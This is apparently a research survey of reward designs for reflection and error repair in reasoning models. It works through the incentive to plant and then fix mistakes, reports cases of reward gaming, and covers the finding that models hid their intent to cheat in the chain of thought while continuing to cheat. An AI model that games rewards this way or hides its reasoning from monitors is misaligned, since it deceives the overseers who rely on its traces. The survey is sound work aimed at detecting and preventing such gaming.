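|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt: the answer is 53 | −1 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Check: multiples of 15 counted twice, so incorrect | +1 | 0.4 | +0.6 |
| Attempt: the answer is 47 | +1 | 0.2 | +0.8 |
| Check: correct | +1 | 0.6 | +0.4 |

The first attempt keeps its negative advantage even though the model later recovers. With step-level GRPO, the rewards for the recovery would partly offset it. S2R also penalises a check like s4, which accepts 53.

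Rewards are given only for whole attempts and verdicts. If the model wrote all six steps of the original trace as one attempt, it would earn +1 and nothing would identify s5 as the useful step. A check that rejected 53 because "there are 34 multiples of 3" would also earn +1, since its verdict is right.

Most of the reported gain comes from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 3,111 examples in the new format raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0% to 81.6% on MATH-500, but fine-tuning it on a similar number of traces from QwQ-32B-Preview gave 80.2%. The process-level rewards have a smaller effect. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 36.7% on seven benchmarks after fine-tuning and 38.2% after reinforcement learning.

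### Having a judge rate the reflection

The methods above infer a reflection's quality from its words or from the answers around it. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind Math-Shepherd) introduces reinforcement learning with effective reflection rewards (RLERR), in which a judge model reads the reflection and scores it.

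Before reinforcement learning, the model learns to criticise its own answers through self-critique fine-tuning:

1. The model answers a question.
2. The same model reads the question and its answer, and writes a critique of whether the answer is correct.
3. The developers keep the critique only if its conclusion agrees with the reference answer.
4. They fine-tune the model to produce the critiques they kept, with the question and the answer as input.

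The third step checks only the conclusion, not the reasons for it, so a critique could replace 53 with 47 for a false reason and still enter the training data. The best mixture had two critiques that corrected a wrong answer for every one that confirmed a right answer. But average accuracy varied only from 60.2% to 61.7% across seven mixtures, so the exact ratio may not matter much.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the judge applies five principles, and the lower ones are prerequisites for the higher ones:

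- **Truthfulness:** the reflection judges the earlier step correctly. It neither invents an error nor approves one.
- **Constructiveness:** it proposes a valid correction or a specific next step.
- **Specificity:** it identifies where the error is.
- **Substantiveness:** it carries out a real check, such as deriving a formula again.
- **Information gain:** it breaks out of a loop or opens a useful new line of reasoning.

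The judge turns these into one score from 0 to 10 for the whole trace.

| Score | What the reflection does |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Claims that a right step is wrong, or confirms a wrong step |
| 3–5 | Repeats the same wrong logic, finds an error without fixing it, or stays vague |
| 6–8 | Finds an error and fixes it |
| 9–10 | Verifies the answer by a different method, or finds a shortcut that greatly simplifies the problem |

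A reflection that fails the truthfulness test gets at most 2, regardless of its length. Step s4 deserves that cap because it confirms a wrong total, while s5 deserves 6 to 8. But the prompt does not specify how to combine several reflections into one score, so a judge that applied the cap strictly would give the six-step trace at most 2. The same cap would apply to the trace that ends at 53 after s4, so the judge would give no credit for the repair.

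The rubric scores a rigorous check of a correct answer higher than the repair of a mistake. An error-free solution followed by a recount in blocks of 15 can get 9 or 10, which at least weakens the incentive to make a mistake in order to fix it. No score band covers a trace without reflection, so the judge has no guidance for scoring the plain solution 33 + 20 − 6 = 47.

The judge also has to do the mathematics itself, because its prompt contains the question and the trace but no reference answer. Wang and colleagues name GPT-4o as an example of a suitable judge. In the results that Ma and colleagues collected, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, while the 7-billion-parameter model that RLERR trains solved 55.6% before RLERR training. On competition problems, such a judge would probably miss many errors and approve many false corrections, although checking a solution can be easier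 than finding one.

### Combining the judge's score with the outcome

RLERR's stated objective is to maximise the expected value of R(q, y), where R is the judge's score for response y to question q. Taken literally, this rewards a correct answer only through the judge's score for the reflection. Yet Wang and colleagues describe their full method as combining reflection and outcome rewards, and report that it works better than either reward alone. They give no formula for the combination.

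The weights could change which response wins. Suppose response A reaches 47 and then adds a vague check, which the judge scores 3. Response B starts by counting 34 multiples of 3, correctly removes the double counting and ends at 48. The judge scores this correction 7.

| Rule | A: right answer, score 3 | B: wrong answer, score 7 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score only | 3 | 7 | B |
| Outcome + judge's score | 4 | 7 | B |
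| Outcome + judge's score ÷ 10 | 1.3 | 0.7 | A |
| Judge's score counts only if the answer is right | 3 | 0 | A |

GRPO normalises rewards within each group, so multiplying the total reward by ten would change nothing, but the relative weights of its components still matter. The first two rules train the model to prefer a well-executed correction over a right answer. Anyone reproducing RLERR should choose the rule deliberately, and the last two are safer.

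### What RLERR achieved

The table shows the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model after each stage, in percent.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6 | 39.4 | 91.9 | 47.1 | 58.5 |
| After self-critique fine-tuning | 60.2 | 45.4 | 92.4 | 48.7 | 61.7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 63.1 | 48.1 | 92.2 | 57.0 | 65.1 |

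Fine-tuning the model on an equal number of its own correct solutions raised the average to only 59.1%, so learning to write critiques helped more than extra practice at solving problems. The reinforcement learning stage added another 3.4 points, but over half of that came from GPQA-Diamond. That benchmark tests science and the training problems were all mathematics, so the gain is hard to attribute to better repair of mathematical errors. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, self-critique fine-tuning barely changed the average (47.2% to 47.3%), but reinforcement learning raised it to 50.7%.

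A separate test measured correction more directly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct answered the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and got 7 right. The RLERR model then criticised and revised those answers. It corrected nine wrong answers (30.0% of the problems) and changed one right answer to a wrong one (3.3%).

| Critic | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right after critique | Critic's accuracy when solving alone |
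|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 2 | 6 of 30 (20.0%) | 55.6% |
| After self-critique fine-tuning | 4 | 1 | 10 of 30 (33.3%) | 60.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 9 | 1 | 15 of 30 (50.0%) | 63.1% |

The recovery rate rose from 1 in 23 (4%) to 9 in 23 (39%), a large change even for such a small sample. The improvement in spoiling comes from one problem.

According to the last column, the untrained model could solve over half of these problems alone, but after it criticised another model's solutions, only a fifth of the answers were right. Seeing those solutions evidently misled it. Training narrowed the gap from about 36 points to 13, so some of the extra repairs may come from the model trusting its own solution more, rather than finding the error in the other one. The errors also came from another model, and models tend to be worse at correcting their own.

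### A high reflection ratio without any repairs

Wang and colleagues measure the quality of reflection with an Effective Reflection Ratio (ERR). Let A_i be 1 if response i is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let R_i be the number of reflections in it, which they estimate from keywords. Then

ERR = Σ A_i × R_i ÷ Σ R_i

This ratio is the share of all reflections that occur in right answers, whatever they did. In one invented trace, the model reaches the correct answer, 47, without a mistake, then writes "wait, let me check" nine times and confirms 47 each time. In another, it counts the multiples of 15 twice, writes "wait" once and ends at the wrong answer, 53. The ratio is 9 ÷ 10, or 0.9, although the model repaired no errors in either trace.

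The ratio falls to 0.1 if the first trace is replaced with the six-step trace, which has one "wait" and a real repair, and the second trace has nine "waits" before its final answer of 53. Accuracy is 50% in both cases, but the pair with the repair scores far lower.

The ratio mixes accuracy with the way reflections divide between right and wrong answers. If a is the accuracy, and m_right and m_wrong are the average numbers of reflections in right and wrong answers, then

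ERR ÷ (1 − ERR) = [a ÷ (1 − a)] × [m_right ÷ m_wrong]

On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model's ratio rose from 0.26 to 0.50 while its accuracy rose from 55.6% to 63.1%. By this formula, wrong answers contained about 3.6 times as many reflection words as right ones before training and 1.7 times as many afterwards. The higher accuracy alone would have raised the ratio only to 0.32.

So the model's reflection changed, but the ratio cannot show how. The model may have made fewer futile checks. It may also have learned to give up sooner on problems it could not solve, since training limited responses to 16,384 tokens, half the evaluation limit. The recovery and spoiling counts are better evidence of repair than this ratio.

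### Practising on failed attempts

A developer can also leave the outcome reward almost unchanged and change what the model practises. Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026) do this with CIPO, the method in *Learning from Failures*. At each training step, the model answers some questions in the usual way. It then answers questions again with an earlier attempt included in the prompt. A new answer earns 1 if it is right, 0 if both it and the earlier attempt are wrong, and −λ if it is wrong but the earlier attempt was right.

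Suppose the prompt contains the trace that ends at 53, and five of eight new answers reach 47. Under GRPO, the five right answers each get an advantage of +0.77, and the three wrong ones each get −1.29. The old trace is part of the prompt, so this update does not reinforce the mistake in s3.

With this method, the model also learns more from near misses. An attempt with one small error tends to produce both successful and failed corrections, so the model can learn what distinguishes them. If an attempt is so flawed that every correction fails, all the advantages are zero.

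Ren and colleagues favour questions that the model sometimes gets right. They also adjust the mix of right and wrong attempts during training, giving the model more right ones to practise on when it starts changing right answers to wrong ones. The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 46.8 |
| GRPO | 59.8 |
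| GRPO with twice as many responses per question | 61.1 |
| CIPO | 64.4 |
| CIPO with attempts collected only before training | 60.5 |
| CIPO with a fixed, equal mixture of right and wrong attempts | 60.2 |
| CIPO without the penalty for spoiling | 57.4 |

CIPO did better than GRPO even when GRPO generated as many responses. But without the penalty for spoiling correct answers, CIPO did worse than ordinary GRPO. Practice at changing answers can evidently hurt performance unless the model also learns when to leave them alone. Old attempts helped less than recent ones, which fits Wu and colleagues' finding that skill at correcting artificial errors transfers poorly to correcting a model's own errors.

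CIPO also improved models' ability to correct answers. On the mathematics part of CriticBench, which tests whether models can judge and correct answers, Qwen3-4B corrected 67.6% of answers before training, 70.7% after GRPO and 75.4% after CIPO. On DebugBench, a code debugging test, a different model scored 62.5% after GRPO and 65.0% after CIPO.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ScRPO*, also train on failed attempts but direct the reward at the explanation of the error:

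1. The model answers each problem 12 times, and the developers keep problems it gets right between 33% and 66% of the time.
2. They save its wrong answers to those problems in an "error pool".
3. Every fifth training iteration, the model sees wrong answers from the pool. The prompt states that the answer was wrong and asks for an analysis followed by a corrected solution.
4. The reward is 1 if the corrected answer is right and 0 otherwise, but training updates the model only on the words of the analysis.

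If the analysis points out that the multiples of 15 were counted twice to get 53, and the new solution reaches 47, training makes that analysis more likely but does not reinforce the new solution. Li and colleagues intend this to teach the model to diagnose errors in other problems too.

The full method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 74.6% to 77.8%, compared with 76.4% for GRPO. Updating the model on the whole response instead gave 76.1%. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the full method reached 64.8%, GRPO 62.5% and updating on the whole response 63.4%. The full method scored highest at both sizes, though the differences are small.

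The reward in the correction stage also rose, from 0.15 to a peak of 0.32 for the larger model. Even at that peak, the model corrected fewer than a third of these errors, although the prompt stated that the answer was wrong. The model also never had to decide whether an answer contained an error, as it must with CIPO's mixture of right and wrong attempts. And if the model identifies the wrong step as the error but its new solution happens to reach 47, training reinforces the false diagnosis.

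### Rewarding revision in writing

These right-or-wrong rewards are not available for essays. *R2-Write* compared models with and without long thinking and found that thinking raised scores by only 0.3% to 1.2% on two writing benchmarks, but roughly doubled or tripled them on AIME 2025. The thinking on writing tasks was mostly planning, with little verification or backtracking.

The researchers therefore built 3,000 training traces that show revision. A model wrote a draft, a judge scored it and explained its faults, and the model rewrote those comments as its own reflection ("Wait, I found that...") before revising. The researchers kept a revision only if it raised the judge's score.

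In reinforcement learning, the judge compares the final text with a good reference text. The answer reward R_a is 1 if the model's text is better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it is worse. The judge also applies the three checks described earlier (on the problem, the proposed revision and the final text) to each reflection. A reflection earns +1 if it passes all three and −1 otherwise, and R_p is the average over all reflections. The total is

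reward = α × R_a + (1 − α) × R_p if R_a > 0, and 0 otherwise

Because R_p is an average, an extra reflection that finds a spurious problem lowers the reward, while in OPERA it would not be penalized. The condition on R_a keeps the model from being rewarded for elaborate reflection that leads to a poor text.

However, that condition would teach the model to prefer a worse text whenever α is below two thirds. If α is 0.5, for example, a text that ties with the reference but has only failed reflections earns −0.25, while a text that loses to the reference earns 0. A simple fix is to score failed reflections 0 instead of −1.

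On WritingBench, Qwen3-8B scored 80.7 after fine-tuning on the new traces, 82.2 after reinforcement learning with the answer reward alone, and 83.8 after adding the reflection reward. On a translation benchmark, the reflection reward made almost no difference. The gain in reflection quality mentioned earlier (from 0.66 to 0.81 on WritingBench) is weaker evidence, because that evaluation uses the same three checks as the reward.

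### Choosing a reward

The designs differ in what a developer must supply and in whether they can distinguish the useful reflection in s5 from the useless one in s4.

| Design | What it needs | Can it tell s5 from s4? |
|---|---|---|
| REA-RL | a word list | no |
| OPERA | a reference response | usually |
| SCoRe | an answer key and two separate attempts | no, it sees only the two answers |
| S2R | an answer key and separate checks | yes, if each is a separate check |
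| RLERR | a strong judge | yes, if the judge scores them separately |
| CIPO | an answer key | no, it sees only the new answer |
| ScRPO | an answer key and a separate analysis | no, it sees only the new answer |
| R2-Write | a strong judge and a reference text | yes |

When an answer key exists, the strongest case is for having the model practise correcting failed attempts. The model cannot raise its reward by adding reflections, no judge has to follow the mathematics, and CIPO improved both problem-solving and correction compared with GRPO. The main weakness is that both training and the correction tests supply the faulty answer in the prompt, so it is still unclear whether the skill carries over to mistakes in the middle of the model's own trace.

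S2R suits a weaker model that has not yet learned to check its answers. Ma and colleagues found that rewarding individual attempts and checks helped less capable models most. S2R also penalizes individual mistakes, while CIPO does so only when the whole answer is wrong.

A judge is worth using when the developer wants to reward a repair inside one continuous trace, or when the task has no answer key. RLERR would be more reliable if the judge also saw the reference answer and scored each reflection separately, so that the failed check in s4 did not cancel the credit for s5. R2-Write ignores reflection when the final answer is poor, a rule that would also be useful for mathematics.

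OPERA's likelihood test takes less compute than a judge, but it should account for the size of each change in likelihood and subtract the decreases. The decrease at s3 would then roughly cancel the increase at s5, and a repaired trace would receive about the same reward as one that was right from the start.

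## Preventing rewards for manufactured mistakes

Only a trace that contains a mistake can get a bonus for repairing one. If the bonus is large enough, getting a step wrong and fixing it scores higher than solving the problem cleanly. A manufactured error is a mistake that a model makes because correcting it is rewarded. The model doesn't have to intend this, because training makes high-scoring traces more likely. If the six-step divisibility trace outscores the clean solution 33 + 20 − 6 = 47, training reinforces the double counting in s3 along with the repair in s5.

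### When planting a mistake pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and each repair in a trace with a right answer earns a bonus b. A model that can solve the problem directly earns 1. If it plants an error instead and repairs it with probability q, its expected reward is

q × (1 + b)

Planting errors is worthwhile for the model whenever the bonus b is greater than (1 − q) ÷ q, where q is the share of planted errors it repairs. That threshold is 0.25 for a model that repairs 80% of them, about 0.053 at 95%, and 0.01 at 99%. So a bonus that is harmless early in training can become exploitable later, as the model gets better at repairing its mistakes.

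The model can also plant n errors and repair each one independently, which earns it an average reward of q^n × (1 + n × b). With q at 0.95 and b at 0.1, the average reward peaks at about 1.20 with nine or ten planted errors, where the model answers only 60% to 63% of the problems correctly.

GRPO worsens the problem because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers to the divisibility problem all reach 47, and one of them contains a planted and repaired error that earns a bonus of 0.01. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 1.01. After normalisation, the trace with the planted error has an advantage of +1.73 and each clean trace has −0.58. If the repair had failed, the planted trace's advantage would have been −1.73. With a 95% success rate, its average advantage is +1.56, although its average reward is only 0.96, compared with 1 for a clean solution. On problems that the model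 otherwise always solves, almost any positive bonus therefore favours planting errors once q exceeds one half.

The obvious remedy is to charge the model b for each break, meaning each step that introduces an error, and pay b for each repair. A planted error then has an expected return of

q × (1 + b − b) + (1 − q) × (0 − b) = q − (1 − q) × b

This is below 1 unless the model repairs every planted error, in which case planting errors neither raises nor lowers its reward. The penalty also works under GRPO, because a solution with a planted and repaired error gets the same total reward as a clean one, so normalisation gives it no advantage over the clean one.

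### Rewards that cancel over a cycle

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) described the general form of this remedy in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. One of the failures they discuss involves a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. Its designers rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not charge it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. To prevent this, a designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays an extra reward for moving from s to the next state s′:

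F(s, s′) = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards. If γ is 1, the extra rewards along any path add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. A path that returns to its starting state therefore earns no net extra reward. Ng and colleagues proved that extra rewards of this form do not change which policy is best.

For reasoning traces, the potential could be b when the current argument has no unresolved error and 0 when it has one. Step s3 then costs b, and s5 earns it back. (A trace that ends with an unresolved error keeps the loss. The proof requires every ending to have the same potential, so a strict version would refund that loss, and the expected return from planting would be q.)

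The running validity score from the two-state verifier can also serve as a potential. In the earlier illustration, the score started at 1 and was 0.98, 0.96, 0.10, 0.13, 0.91 and 0.90 after the six steps. If each step's reward is the change in the score, s3 gets −0.86, s5 gets +0.78 and the whole trace gets −0.10. The trace that ends at 53 gets −0.84. If the designer rewarded only increases, the six-step trace would get 0.81 and a clean solution would get almost nothing.

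The drawback of this approach is that it creates no preference for repair itself, because when rewards cancel in this way, a repaired trace can never earn more reward than an equally good clean one. The rewards only help training find the steps that mattered, and even that help is partial if training credits each step with all the rewards that follow it, as step-level GRPO does. Before normalisation, s5 would get +0.77, but s3 would get only −0.06, because the later repair cancels most of its penalty.

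### Does SCoRe reward a bad first attempt?

SCoRe, which trains a model to answer a problem twice, looks exploitable at first sight. Kumar and colleagues reward both attempts and add the improvement bonus to the second, so the total is

r_1 + r_2 + α × (r_2 − r_1)

Two right answers receive a total reward of 2, while a wrong answer followed by a right one receives 1 + α. Kumar and colleagues recommend an α above 1 and use 10, so the second sequence receives 11. A model maximising this total would get a higher expected reward by answering wrongly first if it could then correct itself more than 18% of the time (2 ÷ 11), assuming it never changed a right answer to a wrong one.

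But training doesn't credit the first attempt with the total reward. According to an appendix, all the experiments used only the instantaneous reward, so the first attempt earns r_1 and none of the bonus. A wrong first answer earns 0 and a right one earns 1, which removes the direct incentive to plant an error.

SCoRe's first training stage also discourages deliberately bad first attempts, because it penalizes first attempts that drift from the original model's. This penalty has a weight of 0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for code, compared with 0.01 for the ordinary penalty. It is meant to stop the model from learning never to change its answer. The second stage relies on the ordinary penalty.

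The results show no sign that the model planted mistakes in mathematics. First-attempt accuracy on MATH rose from 52.6% to 60.0%, and it was also 60.0% when Kumar and colleagues removed the bonus. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, first-attempt accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of about two problems.

Kumar and colleagues also tried crediting the first attempt with later rewards, using a discount factor of 0.8 and an α of 1. The model still learned to leave its answers alone. But planting a mistake didn't earn more reward under these settings, so the result doesn't show that this crediting is safe. A wrong answer followed by a right one gave the first attempt 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, while two right answers gave it 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. With an α of 10, the wrong answer followed by a right one would have earned 8.8. Anyone who reimplements SCoRe in a framework that adds up rewards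 across turns could introduce the exploit by accident.

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, trained two open models with SCoRe, using an α of 10, for comparison with their own method. They report "no discounting across turns", which could mean that the first attempt received credit for the bonus. Qwen3-8B's first-answer accuracy was 55.3%, in line with the other training methods. Gemma-2 9B's was 32.9%, compared with about 37% for the four other methods and 27.0% before training. Planted errors could produce this gap, but so could more ordinary causes, since the first stage held first attempts close to the original model for half of the training and about 5% of SCoRe's first attempts on Gemma had formatting failures.

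### What an error-free trace earns under RLERR

RLERR's judge gives 6 to 8 points for repairing an error and 9 or 10 for verifying an answer by a different method, but its rubric has no score for a clean trace without reflection. The incentive to plant errors depends on what score such a trace would get. The table assumes that the reward is 1 for a right answer plus a tenth of the judge's score, and that a failed repair earns nothing.

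| Trace | Judge's score | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, no reflection, if the judge gives 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Clean, no reflection, if the judge gives a middling score | 5 | 1.5 |
| Planted error, repaired 95% of the time | 7 | 1.6 |
| Clean, then verified by a different method | 9 | 1.9 |

A clean trace needs a score of just over 6 to match the trace with the planted error. The rubric gives a model two ways to improve on a plain correct solution: planting an error or adding a second derivation. The second derivation earns a higher score and is less risky. I therefore expect needless verification to appear before planted mistakes, at least on problems where a second method is easy to find.

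Wang and colleagues acknowledge a related risk that the model becomes too cautious and tries to correct valid steps. The judge should give such a reflection at most 2 points, but only if the judge detects that the original step was right. A simple improvement would be to give error-free traces the top score whether or not they contain reflection. This would remove the incentive to plant errors or pad the trace, but the reward would also encourage checking less.

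### What researchers have observed

No published experiment seems to show that a model learned to plant mistakes to earn a reward for repairing them. The closest thing to a report is in an appendix by Abbasloo and Cheng, who write that the exploit of degrading the first answer so that there is something to correct "has been observed in this codebase". They give no error rates or examples there, so the remark shows that the problem can arise but not how often or under which reward.

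Their own method has the model answer a question, argue against its answer in a separate context, judge whether the objection is right, and then give a final answer. The final reward seems designed to avoid the exploit. It gives 1 for a right first answer, 1 for a right final answer and 0.4 for a correct judgment, for a total of 2.4. When the first answer and the objection are both wrong, a right final answer earns 2 instead of 1. A model that plants a mistake can therefore also earn 2.4, but only if the objection is wrong too and the model finds the right answer without its help. If the objection is right, the model can earn at most 1.4.

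First answers were right 55.6% of the time on Qwen3-8B and 36.9% on Gemma-2 9B, compared with 54.1% and 37.0% for models trained only to answer correctly. This is good evidence that the published version didn't lower first-answer accuracy to create mistakes for the final answer to correct.

Researchers have documented other kinds of reward gaming more thoroughly. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models with process rewards and found that the usual method, valuing a step by the sum of the rewards that follow, made training collapse almost at the start. Their alternative, PURE, values a step by the lowest future reward, which kept training stable. Adding a small share of rewards based on checked answers reduced the gaming further.

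Summing step scores could encourage planted errors, although this collapse didn't involve any. Suppose a PRM scores the six divisibility steps at 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. The sum is 3.8, while a clean solution of three steps at 0.9 each earns 2.7, so the longer trace scores higher even without a bonus for repair. With the minimum instead of the sum, the mistake in s3 keeps its low value regardless of s5, so planting an error brings no benefit. The drawback, as with Best-of-N, is that a whole trace valued this way gets no credit for recovering.

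Liu and colleagues likewise conclude that outcome rewards can outperform process rewards in reinforcement learning, because models can exploit noisy step scores.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a run that added behavioural rewards to the reward for a right answer. At step 1,302, the total reward was still rising while accuracy fell. According to the guide, changing the weights only moves the problem, because the model can still earn behavioural rewards without solving the task.

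In an older example that involved no training, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 as both author and judge of college application essays. The author revised each of 23 essays five times in response to the judge's comments, and people scored the results using the same rubric. The judge's scores stayed high while the human scores fell in the last round. Scores from a copy of the judge that saw only one essay at a time stayed close to the human scores. When author and judge saw different amounts of the earlier exchange, the gap between the judge's and the human scores was no longer statistically significant. The effect was weaker with GPT-4. These results are a reason not to show a judge of reflection its own earlier comments and scores.

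The empty "wait" phrases and fake corrections described earlier are common, but they are poor evidence of gaming. Jiang and colleagues recorded fake corrections from an existing model after telling it that its trace contained an error. That model may have been unable to fix the error. The fine-tuning examples in *S²R* contain staged mistakes, but the developers included them to teach the format.

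### Defences and their costs

The table compares five ways of rewarding repair. It shows the expected reward for a problem that the model can solve directly, assuming a bonus of 0.1 and a 95% chance of repairing each planted error.

| Rule | No planted errors | One | Nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for every repair, whatever the answer | 1.000 | 1.045 | 1.485 |
| Bonus for every repair, only if the answer is right | 1.000 | 1.045 | 1.197 |
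| At most one bonus, only if the answer is right | 1.000 | 1.045 | 0.693 |
| Bonus for every repair, equal charge for every break | 1.000 | 0.945 | 0.585 |
| Same bonus for every right answer with no unresolved error, repaired or clean | 1.100 | 1.045 | 0.693 |

*What Broke & Why* recommends rewarding repairs only when the final answer is right. This limits the damage, because otherwise the reward keeps rising with every planted error even as accuracy approaches zero. But a model that plants one error and repairs it still reaches the right answer, so it earns exactly as much for that error as before. The rule also withholds credit for useful repairs when another mistake makes the final answer wrong. For example, a model that miscounts the multiples of 3 as 34 but correctly removes the double counting ends at the wrong answer, 48, and gets nothing for the correction.

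**Charging for breaks.** An equal charge removes the incentive, provided that the verifier detects the breaks. If it recognises every repair but detects only a share d of the planted errors, the expected return is

q + b × (q − d)

With q at 0.95, d at 0.8 and b at 0.5, this is 1.025, so planting a mistake increases the model's reward again. The designer can prevent this by rewarding a repair only if the verifier has already penalized the model for that mistake. The list of open mistakes from the annotation procedure would provide the record.

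Penalties can also make a model less likely to change its answer. Abbasloo and Cheng apply the same 0.5 penalty for abandoning a right answer and for rejecting a valid objection. After training, Qwen3-8B kept a right answer against a wrong objection 88.9% of the time, up from 53.3%. But when its answer was wrong and the objection was right, it ended on the right answer only 53.3% of the time, down from 84.1%. Overall accuracy after an objection still rose by 12.3 points. The equal penalties are only one part of the reward, so the experiment doesn't isolate their effect, but it shows why developers should measure both how often a model keeps right answers and how often it corrects wrong ones.

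Some methods cap the total reward for reflection. OPERA's reward flattens as productive reflections accumulate, and REA-RL's reward for reflection words cannot rise above zero. A cap removes the incentive to plant long strings of errors, but the first planted error still earns a reward if clean traces can't earn the same bonus. It also leaves some real repairs unrewarded when a hard problem needs several. The method in the last row of the table avoids the incentive altogether by rewarding the state of the final argument, however the model got there.

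If every response in a group starts from the same failed attempt, and training doesn't update the model on that attempt, no response can gain an advantage from a worse start. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this arrangement for image generation. Sixteen revision attempts share one initial image, which training excludes from the update, and each attempt can revise the image over up to three rounds. In mathematics, CIPO and Li and colleagues' ScRPO do something similar by putting earlier attempts in the prompt.

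A model trained to correct finished attempts may not learn to correct mistakes in the middle of a trace. A developer who keeps first attempts fixed during this training also has to train the model separately to improve them.

Developers can track how often a model makes a mistake before its first reflection. First-answer accuracy is easier to measure, but it misses errors that the model introduces and repairs before it proposes an answer. The right comparison is a second training run with the same data and number of steps but no repair bonus. Comparing with the original model can hide the problem, because training usually improves first answers. On Gemma-2 9B, for example, SCoRe's first-answer accuracy was almost 6 points higher than the original model's but about 4 points lower than that of the other training methods.

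Easy problems are the best place to look for planted errors, because the model can reliably repair them there and they are least likely to lead to a wrong final answer. If early mistakes become more common on problems that the model used to solve without errors, while final accuracy stays the same, the repair bonus is a likely cause. An 80% chance of detecting an increase from 5% to 8% in the share of traces with early mistakes, at the usual 5% significance level, requires roughly 1,050 traces from each run. Monitoring doesn't remove the incentive to plant errors, so the developer also has to decide beforehand how large an increase would lead them to stop the run.

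### The objection to grading thinking traces

Most of these defences require a grader to read the thinking trace, which some developers avoid during training. A thinking trace can help people see how a model reached its answer and whether it was trying to cheat. If training rewards traces based on a grader's judgment, the model may learn to write traces that score well but reveal less about what it is doing.

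In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when its thinking revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model hid the intention but continued to cheat at a significant rate. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) gives a theoretical account of such failures, in which correcting one flaw in a reward can push a model abruptly into a subtler way of gaming the reward.

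OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that its practice is to hide the chain of thought from automated graders. Rewarding repairs inside the thinking trace would conflict with that practice, and could teach a model to write convincing corrections that don't affect its answer. Penalizing breaks creates a different risk, since a model can avoid the penalty by not writing down its tentative steps. In the divisibility problem, it might double count, notice the mistake internally and write only the corrected sum, which would make the trace look cleaner but reveal less.

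It is unclear how far this evidence applies to mathematical errors. Baker and colleagues penalised thoughts about cheating while the cheating itself still earned reward, so training strongly favoured concealing those thoughts. A wrong addition earns no reward by itself, so the pressure to hide it should be weaker. Yu and colleagues' results with outcome-only rewards showed that ungraded traces don't necessarily stay informative either.

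A developer who accepts the objection can still train for recovery by putting failed attempts in the prompt and rewarding only the new answer, as CIPO does. The recovery-aware verifier can then choose among finished solutions without its scores entering the training reward. Using those scores to select traces for later fine-tuning would bring back some of the pressure to manufacture mistakes, because the model would learn from traces the verifier scored highly.

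## Comparing recovery-aware scoring with outcome-only checking

A recovery-aware verifier takes much more work to build than a program that compares the final answer with a reference, so a developer needs to know what benefit the extra work brings. During training, that program is the obvious baseline. When a verifier chooses among finished answers, it has no reference, so the baseline is either a scorer trained only on whether answers were right or wrong, or a vote for the most common answer.

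### What a fair comparison holds equal

Both methods should start from the same model and train on the same problems. They should also use the same amount of compute, including the verifier's or judge's, because extra compute helps by itself. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, ordinary GRPO gained 1.3 points just from sampling twice as many responses, so a method that gains one point with a large judge might have gained as much by using that compute to sample more answers.

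The number of test problems determines how small a difference the comparison can detect. Suppose the recovery-aware method alone is right on 4% of the problems, and the outcome-only method alone is right on 2%. Detecting that two-point advantage with 80% probability requires about 1,200 problems, far more than MATH-500 or a single year's AIME provides.

If a recovery-aware scorer beats outcome-only checking in a fair comparison, that doesn't show that recognising repairs helped. The gain could come from the more detailed feedback that any scorer gives when it rates steps instead of answers. To separate the two effects, the developer needs a third scorer that uses the same step labels but cannot raise its score after an error.

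### The published comparisons

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan and colleagues) has the widest set of comparisons, covering selection, search, error location and training. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) adds a training comparison on a very small model. The table lists these results with those for the other methods. Error location is measured by F1 score and the rest by accuracy, all in percent. Each row has its own benchmarks, so the differences are only loosely comparable between sources.

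| Use | Source and setting | Outcome only | With step or reflection scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Gan and colleagues, against an outcome value model | 73.9 | 74.4 | +0.5 |
| Selection | Gan and colleagues, against their verifier without step labels | 74.2 | 74.4 | +0.2 |
| Search | Gan and colleagues, against an outcome value model | 70.0 | 72.2 | +2.2 |
| Search | Gan and colleagues, against their verifier without step labels | 69.5 | 72.2 | +2.7 |
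| Error location | Gan and colleagues, against an outcome value model | 37.6 | 65.8 | +28.2 |
| Error location | Gan and colleagues, against their verifier without step labels | 56.2 | 65.8 | +9.6 |
| Training | Gan and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 63.0 | 65.4 | +2.4 |
| Training | *VeriGate*, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 24.8 | 27.8 | +3.0 |
| Training | *VeriGate*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42.0 | 43.6 | +1.6 |
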